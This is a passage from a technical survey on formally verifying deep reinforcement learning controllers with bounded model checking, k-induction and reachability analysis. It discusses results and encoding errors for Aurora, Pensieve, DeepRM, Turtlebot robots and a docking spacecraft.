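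|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | UNSAT |
| 2 | 2.25 | UNSAT |
| 3 | 3.375 | UNSAT |
| 4 | 5.0625 | SAT |

At depth 4 the verifier might return the run tabulated earlier, which starts at 1 and ends at 5.0625. Only runs that start more than 80/81 from the centre fail this early. A tester who simulated four steps from random starting points would see a failure about once in 81 attempts, while the verifier is certain to find one.

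The UNSAT answer at depth 3 means only that no run that starts within 1 of the centre and obeys T leaves the safe range in its first three steps. A run could still leave it at step 4 as far as this check can show. A series of UNSAT answers is not evidence that the next will be UNSAT. For starts within 0.01 of the centre, for example, the first SAT answer comes at depth 16. With c = 0.5, every depth gives UNSAT, so the procedure runs forever without proving that the loop is safe.

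A search of up to k steps covers all possible runs when no run can last longer than k steps, as with a short video. It is also sufficient for safety properties like Aurora's, where every state is an initial state and the property can be checked on a single state.

### From Verily to whiRL

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented Verily, which they describe as the start of research on formally verifying deep reinforcement learning. They applied it to agents for video streaming, cloud resource management and congestion control, and found undesirable behaviour. Three of them also worked on the 2021 tool whiRL. In the whiRL paper, Eliyahu and colleagues write that the Verily results covered only paths and loops of the shortest possible length, which amounts to checking a single invocation.

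Later work by the same group used whiRL to check longer runs of three agents: Aurora (the congestion controller described above), Pensieve and DeepRM.

**Pensieve**'s six quality levels are bit rates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (Kbps). A higher rate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the viewer's device runs out of downloaded video. The reward rises with picture quality and falls with each interruption or change of quality. The network receives the inputs described earlier (the last bit rate, the number of pieces left, and past download times and speeds), along with the seconds of video in the buffer and the size of the next piece at each of the six rates.

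Pensieve's network outputs a probability for each bit rate, and the player picks a rate at random using those probabilities. Since whiRL handles only deterministic agents, Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always takes the rate with the highest output. Making an agent deterministic can change its behavior. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, proved that if the last four measured speeds are all 1,200 Kbps, Pensieve never gives the 1,200 Kbps rate the highest probability, whatever the other inputs are. A deterministic version of that network would therefore never pick 1,200 Kbps in this situation, although the original agent occasionally does by chance.

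**DeepRM** schedules jobs with the goal of completing as many as possible. Its input is a small, image-like grid showing the processor and memory units in use, the resources each queued job needs, and the number of jobs waiting behind the queue. When the agent schedules a job, it leaves the queue and another may take its place. In the whiRL tests, the cluster has 10 units of processor and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps.

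whiRL's k counts states instead of steps, so the running example would first become SAT at k = 5 in its numbering. The results below use whiRL's k. Eliyahu and colleagues ran every query on a single processor thread.

| Requirement | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora eventually changes its rate in excellent conditions | No violation for k ≤ 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | Violation at k = 2 | Seconds |
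| Aurora lowers its rate under heavy loss with short delays | Violation at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate if such losses continue | No violation for k ≤ 8; no answer for k = 9 or 10 | Seconds for k ≤ 3, minutes for 4 to 6, hours for 7 and 8, over 24 hours beyond |
| Pensieve does not stream a whole video at the lowest quality on a fast connection | Violation at every k from 2 to 8 | Seconds at k = 2, about an hour at k = 8 |
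| Pensieve eventually picks the lowest quality on a very slow connection | No violation for k from 2 to 8 | Same |
| DeepRM schedules a job when the cluster is half full and five small jobs are queued | Reported as verified (see below) | Seconds |
| DeepRM schedules a large job when the cluster is empty | Reported as violated at k = 1 (see below) | Seconds |
| DeepRM waits when the cluster is full and five small jobs are queued | Violation at k = 1 | Seconds |
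| DeepRM waits when the cluster is full and five large jobs are queued | Violation at k = 1 | Seconds |

In the counterexample for excellent conditions, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Together with the result in the row above it, that Aurora never gets stuck at one rate, this counterexample points to a broader problem. In whiRL's formula, a loop at k = 2 is a state that is its own successor, so all ten entries of its history are equal. The verifier found no such state in excellent conditions where the output is exactly zero, but it found one where the output is negative. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero. If the k = 2 counterexample has the form that the formula gives it, Aurora must lower its rate in every steady state that meets the definition of excellent conditions,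 and that is the only reason it passes the check for getting stuck.

No steady history of heavy loss makes Aurora hold or raise its rate, because the search would have found that as a loop at k = 2. The single-state violation must therefore involve varying losses, and Eliyahu and colleagues report that Aurora held its rate under "high and fluctuating" losses. The search did not cover loops too long for k = 8 or losses that never repeat.

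For Pensieve, each k represents a video of k + 1 pieces, one of which the device has already downloaded. The counterexample at k = 8 is a 36-second video in which the agent picks the lowest quality for all eight remaining pieces, although the connection could carry more. Raising k does not widen the search here as it does for safety, because a violation requires the agent to make the bad choice at every step, and a longer run gives it more chances to make a good one. The result for each k therefore applies only to videos of that length. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve avoids high quality on slow connections because its reward penalises interruptions more heavily than wasting a fast connection.

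Each DeepRM result concerns a single invocation, and each query covers few inputs because it fixes both the resource use and the jobs in the queue. The paper is also inconsistent about which requirement whiRL verified. It first names the one about small jobs in a half-full cluster, then the one about a large job in an empty cluster. Later work supports the small-job reading. In *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, an early version of their paper on DeepRM, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) introduced whiRL 2.0, which can also prove some properties for runs of any length. If both studies used the same network, their proof about five identical jobs, described earlier, means that DeepRM never waits with five small jobs in the queue. This behavior satisfies the requirement in a half-full cluster but violates it in a full one.

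Eliyahu and colleagues also ran the Aurora and Pensieve checks during training. The properties that Aurora satisfied at the end of its seven training episodes already held after the first. The others never held, and more training with the same reward would probably not have changed that. The researchers add that they found the violations in modified versions of the agents, and that some of the real systems have hand-written rules that override the network in such cases.

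### Choosing among 780 robot controllers

In their Turtlebot study, Amir, Corsi and colleagues used unrolling to compare agents trained for the same task. They trained 260 agents with each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action, Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and PPO does the same but limits how much the agent changes in each update. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five agents per seed, saved at different stages of training.

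Three of their six queries concern collisions and need only one invocation. In each, one laser sensor reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, so an obstacle is too close for the robot to move forward safely. That sensor points straight ahead, 30° left or 30° right. The other six sensors read at least 0.2 metres, so the robot has room to turn. A violation is an input for which "forward" gets the highest score.

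The other three queries look for endless loops. The robot has no map, so nothing in its inputs determines what its sensors will read after it moves forward. A turn on the spot is predictable, however. The researchers spaced the sensors 30° apart, the same angle as one turn, so a right turn shifts the seven readings by one place:

(l₁, l₂, …, l₇) becomes (l₂, …, l₇, l₈).

Only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30°.

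The query for alternating turns links two copies of the network and requires "right" from one and "left" from the next. This is the endless loop described earlier, because the second turn restores the original readings. The query for a full circle links 12 copies and requires the same turn from all of them, since 12 turns of 30° make 360°. All sensors must read at least 0.2 metres, which excludes cases where the robot is boxed in and can only turn.

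The table gives the number of agents, out of 260 per algorithm, for which the verifier found a violation.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Endless right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left circle | 56 | 5 | 26 |
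| Endless right circle | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 agents, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. The agents' high success rates in training gave almost no indication of these violations.

The collision queries usually took seconds, the two-step queries minutes and the 12-step queries a few hours. About 450 of the 1,560 queries on full circles reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, so the numbers in the last two rows of the table may be too low.

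The UNSAT answers also don't rule out every violation, because Amir, Corsi and colleagues counted a violation only if the unwanted action beat the others by a margin. For collisions, they set this margin so that it exceeded the gap between the best and second-best action in 75% of sampled decisions. They wanted to compare algorithms fairly even though their outputs have different scales, and the margin does help. But an agent that passes might still drive into an obstacle when "forward" scores only slightly higher than the other actions. Proving that it never does so would require repeating the queries with a margin of zero.

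To choose between the two agents that passed, the researchers measured how close each would go to an obstacle. They used the verifier to check whether an agent could choose "forward" with an obstacle a given distance ahead, and found the minimum distance to the nearest centimetre by binary search. One agent could move forward with an obstacle slightly over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never did so below 0.88 metres. The first agent is the better choice because it tends to take shorter paths and can reach targets near obstacles.

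The study also tested a gradient attack, a search that takes less compute. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most raises the score of the unwanted action. The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found. Its share was much higher for Reinforce agents (88%) than for DDQN agents (53%), so ranking the algorithms by the attack's results would have made DDQN look far safer than it was. A gradient attack is still worth running first, because any violation it finds is real and removes the need for a longer query.

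### Containing the cost

In whiRL's query about continuing heavy loss, the running time grew roughly fivefold per step, from seconds at k = 3 to hours at k = 8. At that rate, a verifier 1,000 times faster would get only about four steps further. These depths date from 2021, and verifiers for single invocations have improved greatly since then, but faster verifiers alone will not make long runs quick to verify. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) describe a tool called Reinfier in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*. It still copies the network k times and raises k from 1, and they list long verification times among its limitations.

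Shared history reduces how many values the verifier can vary. Twelve separate copies of the Turtlebot's network have 12·9 = 108 inputs. During a full turn, however, the sensors measure only 12 different directions, so 12 distances, one starting angle and one distance to the target determine all 108 inputs. The query still contains 12·32 = 384 ReLU neurons, but far fewer combinations of active and inactive neurons are possible. These links between inputs don't reduce accuracy, because they hold for the robot as long as the obstacles stay still. However, they restrict the query to turns on the spot, so it cannot find other endless loops, such as a robot driving around the same block forever.

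Tighter bounds help because a ReLU neuron needs no case split if its input is known to be always positive or always negative. In the running example, we can split the initial states into −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1. Within each half, the sign of every later state is known, so each ReLU is always active or always inactive and the query becomes a linear problem. The two halves cover all the initial states, so checking both misses no violations.

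Holding some inputs fixed can make a query easier to solve, but the result then covers fewer cases. Dethise and colleagues tested whether wrong download times could change Pensieve's choice in one particular situation. With all the download times free to vary, their solver had no answer after an hour. With only the four most recent ones free, it proved in about seven seconds that the choice never changes, but this proof does not cover errors in the older values. Their tool can also infer bounds from a dataset by taking the lowest and highest values seen for each input. An UNSAT answer then does not apply to conditions more extreme than those in the data, where an agent is perhaps most likely to fail.

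A decision tree is a simpler policy that can replace the network. It makes a series of comparisons, such as "is x greater than 0.5?", and ends at a leaf that gives an action. Eliyahu and colleagues mention extracting such a policy as another route to verification. The best-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It trains a tree to imitate the network, runs the tree to see which states it reaches, labels those states with the network's actions, and trains again on the larger set. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. A tree with m leaves adds at most m cases per step to the unrolled query, while a network with n ReLU neurons can add 2^n.

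The result then applies to the tree, which can behave very differently from the network. Suppose we replace the controller in the running example with a three-leaf tree that outputs −1 if x > 0.5, 1 if x < −0.5, and 0 otherwise. For every x between −1 and 1, the tree's output is within 0.5 of the network's. With c = 2.5 and a start at x = 1, the run is 1, −1.5, 1, −1.5, repeating forever. From any start between −1 and 1, x stays within 2 of the centre. Bounded model checking of the tree therefore returns UNSAT at every depth, even though the network leaves the safe range at step 4.

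One way to avoid this problem is to deploy the tree itself, which may earn less reward than the network. Another is to use the tree only to find runs, and then check those runs on the network. An UNSAT answer for the tree then proves nothing about the network. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Guy Avni, Thomas Henzinger and Anna Lukina, uses extracted trees in this second way in bounded model checking.

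### Replaying a counterexample

A SAT answer to an unrolled query includes a value for every state and action. Determining whether the failure is real requires checking the network and the environment separately.

The network is easy to check by running the deployed version on each state in the counterexample and comparing its action with the one listed. A mismatch larger than rounding error means the tool encoded the network wrongly or the verifier worked on a different version. Aurora's designers used a different activation function from the one in the verified version, so this comparison would show whether the original agent makes the same mistake.

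One can check the environment by starting a simulator or the real system in the counterexample's first state, applying the network's actions one at a time, and comparing each new state with the counterexample. If T allows several successors, the simulator has to use the sensor error or change in traffic that the counterexample requires, because a failed replay with random disturbances would prove little.

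If some step does not match, the next question is whether any realistic disturbance could produce it. In the earlier example, T is too wide because it allows values of c up to 2.5, while the real c is between 0.5 and 1.5. The counterexample begins with a move from 1 to −1.5, but from x = 1 the real system can only reach states between −0.5 and 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious. The remedy is to tighten T to c ≤ 1.5 and rerun the query, since a real counterexample may still exist. In this case the new query is UNSAT at every depth, because every step at least halves the state's distance from the centre.

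Arithmetic can sometimes expose a spurious run without a simulator. A four-second piece of video at 300 Kbps contains about 1,200 kilobits, so downloading it in one second requires a speed of about 1,200 Kbps. If a Pensieve counterexample gives that piece a download time of one second and a speed of 3,000 Kbps, the run is spurious.

Replay can also reveal mistakes in the links between copies. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate unrolling with three copies of a small two-input network, with inputs x₁ and x₂, x₃ and x₄, and x₅ and x₆. The printed constraint links each xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, which ties x₁ to x₂, although both belong to the same copy. The text describes how each input changes from one step to the next, so the constraint should tie x₁ to x₃ and x₂ to x₄. A query with the printed links could return runs that the described environment cannot produce, which replay would catch. It could also miss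 real ones, which replay would not reveal.

Rounding matters when a loop amplifies small differences. In the running example, a run that starts at 0.988 violates the limit by reaching about 5.002 at step 4, but a run that starts at 0.987 reaches only 4.997 and stays within it. A small error in setting up the replay could therefore hide the failure. Asking the verifier for a run that exceeds the limit by a clear margin makes the counterexample easier to reproduce.

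The starting state needs the most careful checking when I contains every state, as it does for Aurora. The counterexample for heavy loss is a single state with ten entries of history, and the query did not check whether Aurora's earlier decisions could have produced it. On a link with no other traffic, Aurora might always slow down before ten such entries build up. Other senders could still cause the losses, so a fair replay has to include them. The counterexample for excellent conditions is more plausible, because conditions on an idle link with plenty of capacity stay excellent however far Aurora lowers its rate.

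The Turtlebot's environment is a room, so a person can place obstacles at the distances in the counterexample. Amir, Corsi and colleagues took agents that had failed their checks, ran them on the physical robot, and confirmed that they collided and got stuck in loops.

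## Proving a property for runs of any length

Bounded model checking never finishes on the running example with c = 0.5, but induction proves the loop safe with one query. If |x| ≤ 5 at some step, the next state is 0.5·x, which is at most 2.5 from the centre, so no step leaves the safe range. Every run that starts inside the range therefore stays there, however long it lasts.

### Induction over k steps

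The same argument can use several steps at once. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck introduced this method, k-induction, in 2000 to check hardware designs. For a safety property it needs two queries. The base case searches the first k states of a run for a violation:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₂, xₖ₋₁) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ₋₁)).

This is bounded model checking to depth k − 1. The inductive step searches for k safe states in a row followed by a bad one:

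T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ B(xₖ).

The inductive step leaves out I, so x₀ can be any state, whether or not a run can reach it.

If both queries are UNSAT, the property holds for runs of any length. If a run did reach a bad state, at least k safe states would come before the first bad one, because the base case rules out a bad state among the first k. The last k of those safe states, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the inductive-step query, which contradicts that query being UNSAT.

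A SAT answer to the base case gives a run of the model that violates the property, but a SAT answer to the inductive step is inconclusive, because the sequence it gives may start in a state that no run reaches. Trying again with a larger k can help, since fewer unreachable states can begin a longer series of safe steps.

### A delayed version of the running example

Suppose the controller's push takes effect one step late. The state now needs two numbers, the current position x and the next position y, which is already settled:

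x′ = y,

y′ = x + 0.5·N(x) = 0.5·x.

Initially |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, and the requirement is |x| ≤ 1 at every step. A run from x = 1, y = 1 has the positions 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and so on.

At k = 1 the base case is UNSAT, because every initial state has |x| ≤ 1. The inductive step checks whether |x₀| ≤ 1 and |x₁| > 1 can both hold. Since x₁ = y₀ and the query doesn't limit y₀, the verifier can return x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 3. No run reaches that state, but this counterexample still prevents the proof.

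At k = 2, the base case also covers x₁, which equals y₀ and so is at most 1 in size. The query for the inductive step is now |x₀| ≤ 1, |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| > 1. But x₂ = y₁ = 0.5·x₀, so |x₂| is at most 0.5 and the query is UNSAT. The state with y₀ = 3 no longer satisfies the query, because it leads to x₁ = 3, which violates |x₁| ≤ 1.

Another way to complete the proof is to keep k = 1 and strengthen the claim to "|x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1". From any such state, x′ = y is at most 1 in size and y′ = 0.5·x is at most 0.5, so the next state satisfies the claim too. The claim describes an inductive invariant, a set that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves. Any set Inv proves safety if three queries are UNSAT:

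I(x) ∧ ¬Inv(x),

Inv(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ ¬Inv(x′),

Inv(x) ∧ B(x).

With the invariant, the verifier needs only one copy of the network, instead of the two needed for induction at k = 2. However, someone has to think of adding |y| ≤ 1, which is easy in this example, but finding a similar constraint is hard for an agent with 30 inputs.

### Safe loops that resist every k

Raising k does not always help. In the original loop with c = 2.5 and a single initial state, x = 0, the system stays at 0 forever, so it is safe. But the distance from the centre grows by half at each step, so a sequence that starts 5/1.5^(k−1) from the centre (about 0.13 for k = 10) has k safe states followed by an unsafe one at distance 7.5. The inductive step is therefore SAT for every k, and each counterexample starts in a state that no run reaches. The invariant x = 0 proves safety immediately.

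In a system with finitely many states, one can require all the states in the inductive step to differ. If the property is true, the query must then become UNSAT at some k, because a finite system runs out of new states. This requirement does not help with c = 2.5, where the states in each counterexample already differ and there are infinitely many states. Some failures of this kind are unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable.

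A transition relation that is too wide can also prevent a proof. If T includes a move that the real system cannot make, from a safe state to a bad one, the inductive step may stay SAT however large k becomes.

### Proving that something good keeps happening

For liveness, Amir and colleagues use one query, which looks for k states in a row that are not good:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

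Again x₁ can be any state. If the answer is UNSAT, any k consecutive states include a good one, so an infinite run contains infinitely many good states. The proof needs no base case, because the query already covers sequences that start in an initial state.

An UNSAT answer also gives a deadline, since the system never goes k states without a good one. Liveness alone does not require a deadline, and this query cannot prove a property that holds without one. In the running example with c = 0.5, call a state good if |x| ≤ 0.1. If x is never more than 5 from the centre, the query is UNSAT at k = 7, because 5 halved six times is about 0.08. If x can be any number, every run still reaches a good state, but the query is SAT for every k, because some runs start far enough out to take more than k steps.

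### How whiRL 2.0 searches for a proof

whiRL 2.0, the tool that Amir and colleagues built in 2021, alternates between the two kinds of search. At each k it runs a bounded model checking query to look for a violation and an induction query to look for a proof. If neither settles the question, it raises k by one, and it stops at a time limit. The user does not have to guess beforehand whether the property is true.

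Like unrolling, induction needs copies of the network, and the tool again uses the history shared by consecutive inputs to reduce the number of variables. Five consecutive inputs to Aurora, the congestion controller, contain only 42 distinct numbers.

The tool also offers input abstraction. The user names inputs that seem irrelevant to the property, and the tool lets them take any value. This merges many states into one and makes T allow transitions that the original system does not. An UNSAT answer is still valid, but a SAT answer may be spurious, in which case the tool falls back on the original query. In the delayed example, y would be a bad choice, because x′ could then be anything and no proof could succeed. A successful abstraction also shows that the abstracted inputs, which for Aurora could be the five oldest entries in its history, cannot make the agent violate the property.

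Amir and colleagues report four proofs, all from a desktop computer with six cores.

| Claim | k | Running time | What the proof uses from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | 2 | A few seconds | The sliding window of past statistics |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate if heavy loss continues | 5 | About 4.5 hours | The sliding window of past statistics |
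| Pensieve reacts properly to slow downloads | 1 | About 20 minutes | Nothing from T |
| DeepRM ranks job 2 above waiting when all five queued jobs are identical | One invocation | A few seconds | Nothing from T |

The two Aurora rows show how fast the running time grows with k. Eliyahu and colleagues' earlier searches for loops of up to five states under heavy loss took minutes. A loop search requires a state to repeat, which removes variables, while the induction query lets all 42 numbers vary within their ranges.

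### Which proofs depend on the environment

Both Aurora proofs link consecutive states only through the sliding window. The transition relation T does not describe how a new sending rate changes losses or delays, so the proofs need no assumptions about the connection's capacity or other traffic. The heavy-loss proof uses five overlapping windows, which together cover 14 entries of history. If all 14 show heavy loss and short delays, Aurora lowers its rate in at least one of the five decisions. A query about a single decision could not prove this, because Aurora holds its rate on some inputs with heavy loss.

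The claim is still weak. An agent that lowers its rate by 1% once and then raises it by 10% four times would satisfy it, although its rate keeps climbing. Ruling that out would require including the rate in the state.

**Pensieve.** At k = 1 the query contains no transitions, so this result concerns single invocations. Amir and colleagues assume that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, and they fix the buffer at four seconds of video. The environment's dynamics justify that value, because a buffer holding four seconds empties during a download of at least four seconds and then gains the four seconds just downloaded. Under this assumption, "the buffer holds four seconds" is therefore an inductive invariant of the video player, whatever the agent chooses.

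Two other details of the published query narrow the result. Amir and colleagues describe the property as lowering the quality after slow downloads, but the output condition only requires some lower quality to score above the highest one. An agent that picked the second-highest quality on a very slow connection would satisfy it. The query also fixes the last download at the second-lowest of the six qualities. If Pensieve picks any other quality, the next state falls outside the query, so the proof does not cover the rest of the video. Covering it would take the same queries for each of the six possible last qualities and for histories with mixed download times.

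The **DeepRM** proof is the single-invocation proof described earlier. Input abstraction lets the 20 inputs for processor and memory use vary, and the five identical jobs can be small or large. Amir and colleagues also proved that DeepRM never ranks waiting first when the cluster is full and the queue holds five small or five large jobs, so the violations that Eliyahu and colleagues had found were the agent's normal behaviour in those situations. Amir and colleagues conclude that the agent is biased towards job 2, but their query compares job 2 only with waiting, and another job could still score higher.

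### Conflicting results for Aurora

Both Aurora proofs conflict with other published results. Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a violation of the first property. They found a state in excellent conditions that is its own successor and in which Aurora does not raise its rate. Repeating that state k times satisfies the liveness query for every k, so the query cannot be UNSAT for the same network and definition of excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues write only that the earlier tool could not verify the property. They trained several Aurora agents for their study, so the two groups may have analyzed different networks.

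Yang and colleagues checked the four Aurora properties from the whiRL papers with Reinfier, their 2024 tool, which also supports k-induction. Like the whiRL papers, they report a violation of "eventually raises its rate". For "eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss", they list whiRL's result as proven and their own as falsified. They say the whiRL team confirmed a mistake in its papers, and they attribute the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the property.

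Reinfier's encoding of liveness, as printed, does not settle the question either. It requires all the states in a sequence to differ and then checks that at least one is good. An agent stuck forever in one state that is not good repeats that state, so the query excludes the clearest kind of liveness violation. At depth 1, the sequence has only one state, so any state that is not good counts as a violation, even if the agent recovers at the next step. Aurora has such states under heavy loss, which would be enough to produce the answer "falsified".

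Another result from the same paper fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues let the ten sending ratios vary between a lower limit and 100, where higher ratios mean heavier loss, and searched for the limit above which each property holds. They found the same limit, 50.11, for "lowers its rate immediately" and "eventually lowers its rate". The second property is easier to satisfy, so one would expect it to hold over a wider range. A check at depth 1 would produce equal limits. Until someone reruns the queries on one agreed network with a correct encoding, it is safer to treat both Aurora liveness proofs as unconfirmed.

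### Binary search for an invariant

whiRL 2.0 also has a procedure that Amir and colleagues call semi-automated invariant inference. They define an invariant much as above, by splitting the states into a set S₁ that contains every initial state and a set S₂ that contains every bad state, with no transition from S₁ to S₂. The procedure itself is a binary search over the bounds of a single-invocation query. It relies on the fact that narrowing an input range can turn a SAT answer into UNSAT but never the reverse.

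For Aurora under heavy loss, the query keeps delays short, lets all ten sending ratios vary between L and P, and checks whether the output can be zero or more. The user chooses P, and the search finds the smallest L that gives UNSAT, to within 1. Suppose P is 100 and the true threshold is 50.11, the value Yang and colleagues found. The search first tries L = 50.5 and gets UNSAT, then tries 25.75 and gets SAT, and after seven queries it returns 50.5. For excellent conditions, the search keeps the input ranges fixed and varies the output bound instead, to find a limit on how sharply Aurora can lower its rate when it should not. Each search took seconds.

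The printed algorithm for heavy loss assumes that the query is UNSAT at L = P but never checks this. For an agent that never lowers its rate, every query would be SAT, and the algorithm would still return P as a proven bound. One extra query at the returned value would fix this.

The bounds are inductive invariants only trivially. The set of states in which all ten ratios lie between 50.5 and 100 is not closed, because the next entry in the history could be 1. The implication "if all ten ratios lie in that range, Aurora lowers its rate" does hold in every state, because no input violates it, regardless of T. The set S₁ is therefore the entire state space, which no transition can leave. Yang and colleagues likewise treat these bounds as the result of verifying a single invocation.

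Finding a true inductive invariant is harder because closure under transitions is not monotone. In the delayed example, the candidate "|x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ b" fails with b = 2 because x′ can be 2, and with b = 0.4 because y′ can be 0.5. Narrowing the candidate strengthens both the assumption about the current state and the conclusion to be proved about the next, so one cannot tell from a failure alone whether to raise or lower b.

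The bounds are still useful because they hold for every input, so researchers can add them as constraints to any later query about the same network. They also revealed differences between agents that had earned similar rewards. Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora agents on the same data and compared when each failed to lower its rate under heavy loss. Some failed only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. The threshold of 50.11 with an upper limit of 100 suggests that Yang and colleagues tested an agent of this kind. Other agents failed once the ratios exceeded a particular value, regardless of the proportion between them.

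### Induction with a model of the physics

When an agent controls a physical object, T must describe how the object moves, which takes more than a sliding window. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses k-induction to prove that a simulated spacecraft eventually docks with another. The state consists of the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane, and the agent chooses the thrust in two directions. The paper models the motion with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how two objects in nearby orbits move relative to each other. Over a fixed time step, these equations make the next state a linear function of the current state and the thrust, so a verifier for piecewise-linear constraints can handle them without further approximation.

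The original docking region is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, which is not a linear constraint. Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a square 0.7 metres wide. The corners of the square are 0.495 metres from the centre, so reaching the square implies reaching the circle.

They also changed the agent and its task to make the proof feasible:

- They cut the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, and replaced the hyperbolic tangent with ReLU.
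- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit that depends on distance, because these made irregular paths more likely.
- They reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5.
- They rewarded the agent for reducing |x| + |y| instead of the straight-line distance, because the invariant in their proof uses |x| + |y|.

The agent they verified therefore solves a much easier problem than the original benchmark, and they describe larger starting distances as ongoing work. Several other methods, which over-approximate the reachable states, failed to prove anything useful on the same task.

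Besides designing the agent around the proof, another way to make induction succeed is to have a person find the invariant and prove the part that concerns the environment. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes a method of this kind called VerSAILLE. In the running example, a person would first prove that if |x| ≤ 5 and the action u satisfies |x + c·u| ≤ 5, the next state is also in the safe range. A neural network verifier would then check that N(x) satisfies this condition for every x between −5 and 5. Together, the two results would prove safety for runs of any length.

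For real systems, the person writes the first proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems governed by differential equations. The neural network verifier never has to handle those equations, so they can be nonlinear and describe continuous time. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the second check. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the method to a car. Its safety criterion is that, for every input inside the proven invariant, the network's output satisfies a condition derived from the KeYmaera X proof. A person has to do the hard part, which is finding an invariant that holds for the physics and that the trained network can satisfy.

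*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also reduces the computation needed to use several steps. It applies to closed loops in which increasing any component of the state never decreases any component of the next state. The delayed example has this property, so computing one step from each of two corners is enough to check that no transition leaves the set |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. The corner (1, 1) leads to (1, 0.5), the corner (−1, −1) leads to (−1, −0.5), and every other state in the set leads to a state between those two. To check k steps, one runs the loop forward k times from each corner instead of linking k copies of the network in a query.

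The paper uses this shortcut to establish k-step conditions on a barrier function, a function of the state that separates safe states from unsafe ones. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) also combines k-induction with barrier functions, for systems with unknown equations. The corner shortcut requires the closed loop to be monotone. The theorem in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* ensures this by assuming that the environment and the policy are each monotone. The loop in the delayed example is monotone even though its policy is not monotone in the theorem's sense, since the controller's output falls as x rises but the next state does not. Ordinary training guarantees neither a monotone policy nor a monotone loop, so engineers who want to use the shortcut have to design the loop to be monotone.

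## Computing the states the loop can reach

Reachability analysis computes a candidate invariant, so a person does not have to find one by hand. It starts from the set of initial states and works out, step by step, a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach.

### The procedure

Let X_t be the exact set of states that the loop can be in after t steps. This set usually has too complicated a shape to compute, so a tool computes a simpler set X̂_t that contains it. One step of the calculation goes as follows:

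1. Bound the network's outputs over X̂_t.
2. Push the states and the outputs through the environment model to find the possible next states.
3. Enclose those states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box (one interval per state variable). This is X̂_{t+1}.
4. Compare X̂_{t+1} with the unsafe set and the goal set, then repeat.

The loop is safe for T steps if none of the sets from X̂_0 to X̂_T overlaps the unsafe set. Every run reaches the goal if some X̂_t lies entirely inside the goal set. This test is stricter than necessary, because runs may reach the goal at different times. Suppose a car can start either 10 or 20 metres before a checkpoint and drives at a fixed speed. It passes the checkpoint from both starts, but at different steps, so no X̂_t lies entirely inside the checkpoint. Analysing the two starts separately solves the problem.

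A failed test is inconclusive, because the part of X̂_t that overlaps the unsafe set may contain only states that no run reaches.

The calculation can also prove safety for runs of any length. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) stops it when a new set lies inside the previous one, X̂_{k+1} ⊆ X̂_k. Every state in X̂_k then leads back into X̂_k, so the union of the sets computed so far is an inductive invariant, and the loop is safe forever if that union contains no unsafe state.

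### Why chaining a good verifier is not enough

Steps 1 and 2 look like a job for an ordinary neural network verifier followed by some arithmetic. The running example shows what goes wrong. Let c = 0.5, so that

x′ = x + 0.5·N(x),

and let runs start in [−1, 1]. Since N(x) = −x, the true set halves at every step.

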